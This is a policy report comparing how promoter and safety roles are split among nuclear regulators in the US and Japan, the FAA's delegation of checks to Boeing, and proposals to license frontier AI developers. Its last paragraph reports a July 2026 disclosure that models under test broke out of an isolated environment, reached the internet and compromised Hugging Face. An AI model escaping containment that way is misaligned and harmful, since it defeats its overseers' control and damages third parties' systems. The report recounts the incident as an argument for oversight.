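Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It also reduced licensing fees and set up prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026).

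This is weaker than the AEC's duty to encourage the industry, because a regulator can decide quickly without favouring a particular outcome. But the NRC's senior staff official, Mike King, told a meeting that the Act and a later executive order called on the agency "to enable the safe, secure, and efficient deployment" of new reactors, according to an NRC transcript. An official who has to enable deployment will find it harder to refuse a licence than one who only has to protect the public.

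Executive Order 14300, one of four orders on nuclear power that President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge an applicant. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC pays for any extra hours. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear operator, had complained of delay and of having to answer "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

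Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* reports that the order also gave the NRC nine months to propose a rewrite of its rules and 18 months to finish it. By the second deadline, 23 November 2026, the NRC had finished several parts. In March it approved a new licensing route for advanced reactors, begun under an earlier law. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the final version drops a draft requirement for operators to keep the public's radiation dose "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relies on the NRC's general radiation standards instead. The largest parts of the rewrite came late. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal in July, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported that a further overhaul of licensing and oversight was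 still at the proposal stage in September.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. The 1974 Act appeared to forbid removal without a stated cause. The Supreme Court weakened that protection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that, after the ruling, commissioners can be protected only if their agency "exercises no part of the executive power". The NRC is unlikely to qualify, because it issues licences and punishes violations. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence,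 according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

The NRC had all five commissioners in May 2026, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, had won Senate confirmation with support from both parties. But any commissioner who votes against a reactor the president wants now risks dismissal. Seth Cohen, a Department of Energy lawyer who later became the department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told colleagues in 2025 to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. One official's boast does not prove that the NRC obeys the department, and the changes the NRC made to the hearing rule suggest that it still listens to others.

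More than 400 people have also left the agency since Trump took office, according to ProPublica, with heavy losses among experienced staff and reactor safety teams. *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reported that the NRC's budget request for 2027 is about 8% below the previous year's. In early 2026 NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document described in Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026). The plan would spare the inspectors based at each plant, typically two, but it would weaken the year-round supervision that is the NRC's reason for keeping licence renewals so narrow.

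### Reactors authorised by the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's work of developing and promoting reactors. It has always been able to authorise some reactors itself, but until recently it used that power only for a small number of experiments on government property. Another of the May 2025 orders directed it to approve at least three private test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of having them running by 4 July 2026. The NRC does not license these reactors. Under one bill in Congress, the department would also evaluate advanced AI models.

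A developer must complete five stages: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. The department had approved the preliminary analysis for Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah by February 2026 and approved the final one on 23 April, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). In June the reactor became the first under the department's authority to start up outside the national laboratories.

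While companies were preparing these applications, the department was rewriting its safety rules and giving the new versions to the companies without publishing them. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the rules. The new versions weakened groundwater protection and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. The department said that it had removed unnecessary regulation without reducing safety, and that sharing early copies was part of developing the rules. NPR replied that its copies were marked "Approved". NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the department later put the rules online, and that a laboratory official notified NPR, which had filed a request for their release.

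Some of the deleted pages may have been useless, and page counts are a poor measure of safety. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the companies could comment on drafts of the rules that would bind them while outsiders, who had never seen the rules, could not object.

On 4 June a reactor built by Antares Nuclear in Idaho became the first in the programme to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself (Associated Press, *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone*, 2026). At the end of the month the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the president's goal, and on 4 July it celebrated a fourth reactor (Department of Energy, 2026). An agency that celebrates each approval as its own achievement has some reason to avoid refusing one. Most of the department's original 11 projects missed the July date, but they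 could have been delayed by slow construction as easily as by strict review.

The test reactors that met the goal did so at almost no power, so they produced few of the radioactive by-products that make an accident dangerous. The department's judgement will matter more when reactors run at full power for months. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that in late October the department approved the first safety analysis to cover full-power operation, for a one-megawatt reactor built by Radiant. In November, Radiant was still in the last stage, the readiness review.

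Companies that want to sell commercial reactors will generally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC will now review evidence that the Energy or Defense department has already accepted. A rule that the NRC finished in October 2026 lets applicants reuse data and analysis from reactors those departments have tested. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify every difference between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance for reviewing such designs took effect on 23 November.

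Reusing good test data is sensible because repeating an experiment costs money and may add nothing. Opponents of the rule feared that it would let companies avoid independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. That is a real legal safeguard, but a shrinking staff with a fixed deadline will be tempted to accept the analysis of a department that wants the reactor built.

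### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated power reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the ministry's other offices, so a safety inspector might later work for people whose plans he had obstructed. A separate commission gave a second opinion but had little power. In 2011, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a 2007 public meeting.

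In February 2011 NISA approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, which was about to turn 40. On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without cooling, the cores of three reactors, including the oldest, melted.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its July 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, but NISA had not forced the company to prepare for one. The commission also found that, years earlier, the regulators had told operators they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked the operators to supply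 the justification.

The report described the regulators' independence as "a mockery". It also criticised their lack of expertise, which moving them to another ministry would not fix by itself.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent, and is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. A "no-return rule" was meant to stop its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The Diet also gave the NRA the power, which NISA had lacked, to make existing reactors meet new safety standards, and every reactor had to pass a review under them before restarting.

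Tsuruga 2 was the first reactor to fail a safety review by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Japanese rules forbid operators to place essential reactor buildings above an active fault. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, applied for permission to restart in 2015 and argued that a nearby fault was not active and did not continue under the reactor. The NRA twice interrupted its review because of problems with the company's documents, including altered descriptions of rock samples. On 13 November 2024 it rejected the application because the company could not rule out that the fault was active or that it continued under the reactor.

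The company, like most licence applicants, had the burden of proof, and the NRA enforced that requirement even though refusal left a large reactor idle. The company said it would collect more evidence and apply again.

### Japan's industry ministry gets the operating period

After Fukushima, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. By mid-2024 the NRA had approved all eight extension requests it had decided, so it was no stricter about age than the American NRC.

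A law passed in May 2023 moved the decision on operating periods to Japan's industry minister. The basic limit remains 60 years, but an operator can ask to exclude time that a reactor spent shut down for safety reviews, court orders and similar reasons. For example, a reactor that started in 1975 and was shut down for 12 years for these reasons could run until 2047, when it would be 72 years old. When deciding, the minister considers electricity supply and climate goals, among other things. The new system took full effect in June 2025.

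The NRA still decides whether an old reactor is safe. Once a reactor is 30 years old, its operator needs the NRA's approval for a plan to manage ageing, and must get a new approval at least every ten years. Supporters of the law argue that a safety regulator should not decide how long a country relies on a power station, because that is a question of energy policy. A ten-year review also examines the condition of each plant, whereas an age limit applies equally to well-maintained and poorly maintained reactors.

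One of the five NRA commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change in February 2023, saying that no new scientific finding justified it and that it did not make reactors safer. Critics objected to unannounced meetings between NRA staff and industry ministry officials while the ministry was preparing the change. Under the law, operators also get back the years they lose to a safety review, even when their own poor evidence prolonged it. A fixed age limit is crude, but it works even if the regulator is weak, and Japan had recently had a weak one.

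### Safer plants or fewer plants?

Japan provides the best evidence that separation improves safety. Before separation, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) knew that a tsunami might disable Fukushima Daiichi and let the plant keep running. Its independent successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), kept Tsuruga 2 shut because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Both regulators faced an uncertain natural hazard at a valuable plant. However, the Fukushima accident also changed public opinion and brought stricter rules, so even NISA might have kept Tsuruga 2 shut afterward.

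The American record is less clear. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened, so separation had not made the regulator good at its job. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. Although the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, its inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

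In an interview with Nilsen, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared the present pressure on the agency to the pressure in Japan before Fukushima. The comparison is fair as a warning about political influence, but less fair as a description of American plants, which still have NRC inspectors on site and a strong safety record.

The opposite complaint is that a regulator with no stake in electricity will block plants that would benefit the public. Suppose a reactor would bring $10 billion of benefits over its life and a serious accident would cost $200 billion. The public gains if the chance of an accident is below 5%. A promoter that counted only half of the damage would accept a chance of up to 10%. An official who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for the electricity has a reason to delay the reactor however small the chance. American law partly guards against this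 by requiring reactors to provide "adequate protection", not to be free of risk.

The NRC's reviews probably added delay and expense, but they don't fully explain America's shortage of new reactors. The American Action Forum, a think tank quoted by Broadband Breakfast, estimated that the NRC had approved only two plants under the 1989 licensing framework. But the NRC has also licensed several plants that their owners never built, including two more reactors at Turkey Point, because permission alone did not make new reactors affordable. Nor did it refuse to let existing plants run for longer. NBC Los Angeles attributes the closure of a dozen older reactors to competition from cheap gas.

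Japan's experience supports the complaint better. The country had 54 power reactors before the accident and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2024. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices, which led people to use less energy and caused more deaths in very cold weather. But the NRA caused only some of the delay, since courts and local governments also kept reactors closed and some owners chose to scrap theirs.

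More staff and firm deadlines can reduce delay without letting a promoter make the decision. The United States has set deadlines while the NRC has been losing staff. In mid-2026, Congress's audit office reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations the office had made a priority a year earlier (GAO 2026). The office's current priorities include ensuring that the NRC has enough knowledgeable staff to review licences. A regulator short of experts can meet a deadline by refusing applications it has not had time to understand, or by trusting someone else's analysis. Because the president wants the reactors and can probably fire the commissioners, the NRC is much more likely to trust someone else's analysis.

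## Aviation in the United States: a changed mandate, delegated checks and shorter renewals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and until 1996 the law also required it to promote aviation. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict of interest, but it kept the FAA as one agency and changed a few phrases in the law. Delegation is now a harder problem for the FAA, because Boeing employees carry out many of the FAA's checks on Boeing.

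### Certificates, and which of them expire

The FAA calls its licences certificates. An airline needs an operating certificate before it can carry passengers. The View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains the main certificates for aircraft. A type certificate means that a design complies with the safety rules. A production certificate means that the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft that match the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

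These certificates normally have no end date. An airline's operating certificate, a type certificate or a production certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. An airworthiness certificate stays valid as long as the owner keeps the aircraft registered and properly maintained. Boeing therefore does not have to renew its production certificate, and the FAA relies on inspections to check whether the company still qualifies.

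Boeing's permission to carry out checks for the FAA expires, so delegation is the part of aviation licensing that most resembles the renewal of a school's charter. The licences that the FAA gives to companies launching rockets also expire.

### What Congress changed in 1996

In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and some legal scholars argued that one agency could not both protect passengers and promote the industry. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* reports that Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to re-examine this "dual mandate". Congress changed the law that October.

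The U.S. Congress headed the new section "Elimination of dual mandate", but the changes were smaller than that suggests:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | No ranking above other aims | "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate air commerce | In the way that best promotes "its development and safety" | In the way that "best promotes safety" |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
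| The FAA administrator's duty | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the "safety of air commerce" |

The U.S. Code still includes the duty to consider "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote in a report published by Congress that they intended no changes in the FAA's "current organization or functions", and that the provision addressed "any public perceptions" of a conflict.

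The ranking has some value, because an official who puts an airline's costs ahead of safety now goes against the statute. It helps less with the usual question of how much evidence of safety is enough, because an official who wants the industry to grow can sincerely rank safety first and still accept weak evidence.

### How delegation works

The FAA set up its present delegation system, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2009 to standardise its supervision of companies and reduce its own workload. At Boeing it works roughly as follows:

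1. The FAA sets the safety standards and decides which tasks Boeing may perform. These have included inspecting aircraft, assessing parts that depart from the approved design and issuing airworthiness certificates.
2. Boeing's ordinary engineers and factory workers design and build the aircraft, and supply data to a separate unit within the company.
3. A member of that unit decides whether the data show compliance, and makes the finding on the FAA's behalf.
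4. The FAA supervises and audits the unit. It can take tasks back, and it decides whether to renew the whole arrangement.

Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, but they legally represent the FAA when doing this work. Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025) cites a 2024 report that the unit had more than 1,000 members. The FAA is supposed to check that they have enough authority and time to work without pressure from the rest of the company. It also reserves some decisions, including the approval of major new versions of an aircraft.

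The unit's members have a personal incentive to sign, because refusing may delay a delivery and annoy a manager the same day, while signing wrongly will probably never lead to an accident. FAA managers thought the pressure was greatest at the final inspection, because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft until it has an airworthiness certificate. Private verifiers paid by AI developers would face similar pressure from their clients.

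Part of that pressure came from the timetable. According to a Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), Boeing could present an aircraft to its own unit at any time, even if a delivery deadline left too little time to inspect it. When FAA staff took over these inspections, they made Boeing schedule them in advance. A rule like this protects inspectors from being rushed, whether the company or the government pays them.

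### The two 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

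The most detailed congressional account is the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and had cut costs.

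Boeing had assumed that pilots could deal with an MCAS failure, although most did not know the software existed. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator to recognise and respond to an unwanted activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this result to the FAA, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts.

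No rule required Boeing to disclose the test. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee called the omission "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued that companies should have to disclose such results. Without that requirement, a regulator that relies on a company's data may never learn about a test that went badly.

The committee also found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within Boeing but not with the FAA, and the company did not make adequate design changes. The failure was in the reporting line rather than in expertise, since the employee had noticed the problem.

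Delegation does not explain everything that went wrong. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts already worked for the government, so moving every Boeing inspector onto the public payroll would not have prevented this.

The FAA replied that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", but it welcomed the scrutiny and promised improvements, in a statement quoted by AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

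### The reform law of 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under one of its main limits on delegation, the FAA may not delegate certain work on safety-critical design features until it has reviewed and verified all assumptions about how people such as pilots will behave. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, summarised this limit in a letter to the FAA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The limit responds directly to the four-second assumption about MCAS.

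The law also required the FAA to eliminate or minimise interference with the employees who act on its behalf, and to appoint an independent expert panel. In February 2024, more than three years after the law passed, the panel reported that Boeing's arrangement still gave managers opportunities to retaliate against these employees, which affected how well the employees could do their work for the FAA.

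The FAA was slow to carry out the rules on interference. In September 2022 it ordered companies to report allegations and rewrite their manuals. Boeing sent its new text in December, and the FAA took more than two months to tell Boeing that the text lacked key details. The approved manual came out in June 2023. Before then, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, though it still left out details the FAA needed.

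The FAA was then slow to resolve allegations of undue pressure. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. An allegation is not proof of pressure, but a wait of more than a year may discourage employees from speaking up.

The approval of the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, suggests the FAA now delegates less of the important work. When it approved the design in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work in areas including flight controls, human factors and crew alerts. The review took almost a decade, but some of that time went on design changes the FAA required, so its length is a poor measure of how much delegating less slows approval.

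### A three-year renewal in place of five

Boeing's authority to act for the FAA came up for renewal in May 2022. Boeing asked for five years and received three, according to KTAR's *Federal regulators say they will keep closer eye on Boeing* (2022). Ian Won, who managed the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that the FAA would review the independence of the Boeing unit that acts for it, interference with the unit's members, how quickly Boeing takes corrective action, the company's checks on itself and its system for managing safety risks. He expected "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal.

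These conditions resembled those a charter school or casino must meet, but they had no thresholds. For instance, Won did not say how many complaints of interference would be too many, or what would happen if Boeing met four of his conditions and failed the fifth.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authority for three more years. It had monitored "specific criteria" and seen "improvements in most areas", according to Air Freight News' *US FAA extends program allowing Boeing to conduct agency tasks like inspections*. That is less than Won had asked for, because some areas had not improved. Cantwell had written to the FAA in April to ask for an analysis of whether Boeing had met the 2022 conditions.

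A threat to refuse renewal outright was hardly believable, because the FAA would have had to replace the work of more than 1,000 people, and approvals for Boeing's aircraft would have slowed or stopped until it did. View from the Wing says that the FAA has historically assigned fewer than 100 engineers to Boeing. Delegation had thus made the FAA dependent on the company whose permission it was reviewing. A shorter term placed little burden on the FAA, but also little on Boeing, because the company kept its powers throughout.

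### Taking back one task

The FAA could more easily withdraw a single delegated task. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had a series of production defects. FAA employees then inspected the aircraft, while Boeing kept the rest of its delegated work.

In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to give the task back. The official who drafted the request said quality had steadily improved. But the inspector general's staff analysed that official's 737 data and found that the average number of problems per inspection rose by about 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three over the period. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787, too few to show a trend.

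The officials also did not know about the investigations into undue pressure, which another group at the FAA was handling. When auditors asked for the criteria for returning a task, the FAA said it had some but could not produce them. It later accepted a recommendation to set "specific and measurable" criteria.

The FAA had its own reason to return the task, because its staff had carried out more than 900 of these inspections and could have spent the time on other work. This may have made officials more willing to believe that quality had improved.

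### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Alaska Airlines had received the aircraft about two months earlier. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken afterwards showed the plug closed, with retaining bolts missing from three visible places.

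At the time, only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA must have certified this aircraft. Its inspectors probably could not see the bolts by then, because the cabin lining would have covered them. The failure therefore weakens the argument that public employees should do the final inspection and strengthens the argument for inspecting aircraft during assembly.

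The FAA's record on that second kind of inspection was poor. It carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to look at, often based on their previous experience, and mostly visited on weekday day shifts. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA had no full record of which ones it had audited. On at least three occasions, inspectors also accepted "institutionalized inertia" at a supplier as the cause of a problem without making Boeing address the supplier's culture.

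### The production cap

After the door plug failed, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviews of the production lines that Yamat and Funk (2025) described as extensive. In May 2026 Boeing completed a "capstone review" with the FAA for a rate of 47 a month, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*.

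Unlike suspending the production certificate, a cap keeps the factory open and existing aircraft flying, so the FAA can impose it without grounding travellers or putting thousands of people out of work. It also lasts until the company improves, whereas the company pays a fine only once. If each aircraft brought in, say, $50 million, holding Boeing to 38 a month when it could build 47 would delay $450 million of revenue every month.

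However, the cap hurts Boeing only if it could otherwise build more than the limit, and customers have few other suppliers. Boeing had more than 6,200 aircraft on order in April 2026, and a new customer for a 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s, so much of the revenue is delayed rather than lost.

Some evidence suggests that Boeing now accepts a slower pace in each factory. It had once hoped to build 57 aircraft a month at Renton. In May 2026 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told an investor conference that the plant could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes", and that Boeing was opening another line in Everett, Washington. This is the company's own account, but Boeing would have little reason to tell investors that its new processes limit production if they existed only on paper.

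### The alternating weeks

The FAA (2025) announced on 26 September 2025 that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends.

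On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) gave Boeing the task back for all aircraft of both types, starting three days later. Its main evidence was that inspections by Boeing and by the FAA over eight months had led to "comparable production quality findings". The FAA promised to keep auditing the factory and monitoring the safety culture.

Alternating weeks make a much better test than the one officials relied on in 2023. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so if Boeing's inspectors were more lenient, they should have found fewer problems. Suppose each group inspected 150 aircraft and findings per aircraft had a standard deviation of 5. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 5 × √(2/150), or about 0.6, so a gap of more than about 1.2 findings per aircraft would be unlikely to arise by chance.

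The same test would probably miss a rare but dangerous fault. If one aircraft in 1,000 left the factory with bolts missing, a group of 150 would have only a 14% chance of including one. Inspections of both groups would also miss a fault hidden behind the cabin lining, so their findings would still be comparable.

Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so they had every reason to be careful during those eight months. The FAA could have addressed this by continuing to inspect a random sample of finished aircraft, but it announced no plan to do so. It described the findings as comparable, but neither of its statements gave the number of findings or a threshold at which it would take the task back.

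### Launch licences and a remaining duty to promote

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation licenses rocket launches and re-entries and still has an explicit promotional duty. A 1984 law made the Department of Transportation responsible for regulating and promoting commercial launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*. The office's mission, as stated in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document, is to protect the public and "to encourage, facilitate, and promote" American launches.

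An operator's launch licence lasts up to five years and is meant to protect people and property outside the rocket, along with national security and foreign policy. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of the people on board, to let the industry grow and learn. The ban was supposed to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it to 2028.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, the FAA said before the latest extension that the ban did not need to continue and that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The FAA therefore wanted to move towards regulation sooner than Congress did, despite its duty to promote the industry, and removing that duty would not have ended the ban.

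Congress's audit office, GAO, nevertheless suggested in 2006 that Congress revisit the duty if a forthcoming study did not fully address the possible conflict of interest. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* still listed the conflict among the FAA's challenges in 2011.

Growing demand has since made the job harder. The office licensed 113 operations in the 2023 fiscal year, three times as many as in 2020, and the FAA (2024) listed keeping up with demand first among its challenges. The agency described its role as "to enable safe space transportation", much as a senior official of the nuclear regulator spoke of enabling new reactors.

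The safety record is hard to interpret because the licence covers danger to the public, and a rocket can explode over an empty ocean without causing any. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) counted 50 mishaps, such as explosions, in 433 launches between 2000 and January 2023. That rate, about 12%, would be unacceptable for airlines. GAO also said the FAA should improve how it investigates mishaps.

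### Should Boeing's employees do the FAA's work?

The practical case for delegation rests on staffing and expertise. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers of all kinds. The FAA does not need as many engineers as Boeing, since checking a design takes fewer people than creating one. But some of the knowledge needed to check a design exists only inside the company, so a government inspector would have to rely on Boeing's engineers anyway.

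Supporters of delegation can also cite the safety record of US airlines, which had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the FAA's work. But airlines, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers contributed to that record too, so it does not show that delegation is harmless. It also excludes both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

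The case against delegation rests more on information that did not reach the FAA than on bad inspections. That information includes the simulator test and the concerns an employee raised in 2016. If the FAA hears of no problems, it cannot tell whether an inspector found none or was afraid to report them.

Delegation can also weaken the regulator over time. FAA engineers who no longer examine designs or inspect aircraft may lose the skill to judge other people's work, which would make it harder for the agency to take a task back. The inspections of 2019 to 2026 are evidence that the FAA could still take back the inspection of finished aircraft, which mostly requires enough inspectors and hours. Taking back the engineering work on a new design would be much harder.

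The evidence therefore favours delegating routine checks and having the FAA keep those on new or safety-critical systems, as the 2020 law partly requires. Separating the two is difficult, as MCAS shows. The software was both new and safety-critical, but the FAA had to depend on Boeing to explain how dangerous a failure would be.

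## Proposals to license frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Congress has never passed a law requiring a company to hold a licence before it trains or releases an AI model. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and campaigners have repeatedly proposed such a requirement. As of December 2026, several bills and drafts would let the federal government block a model it considers dangerous. Their sponsors have focused mostly on how a developer would get permission, and less on when anyone would review it or what the licensing authority might lose by revoking it.

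### Altman's testimony and the first Senate framework

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. He said the agency should be able to "take that license away" from a developer that breaks safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

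Critics suspected that an established company wanted a barrier against newcomers, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.25% of it, while a company with revenue of $100 million spends half. Altman proposed exempting developers below the threshold. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the United States. That reversal is hard to explain if licensing plainly favoured OpenAI. By September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders calling for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

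Two months after Altman's first testimony, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences to deploy a model and licences to develop one, which would regulate more of a company's research. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in a one-page framework. Companies making sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

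The framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit capture and the movement of people between regulator and industry. Few later proposals address these conflicts as directly. The framework did not specify how long a licence would last or how the body would be funded. Making the body independent has become harder since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president can now probably dismiss the heads of any licensing agency.

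### Which companies and which models

Smith's 2024 proposal would split permission among the data centre's owner, the company training the model and the company releasing it. An incident in July 2026 is a good argument for covering the stages before release. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One of the models was unreleased, so a licence that applied only at release would not yet have covered it.

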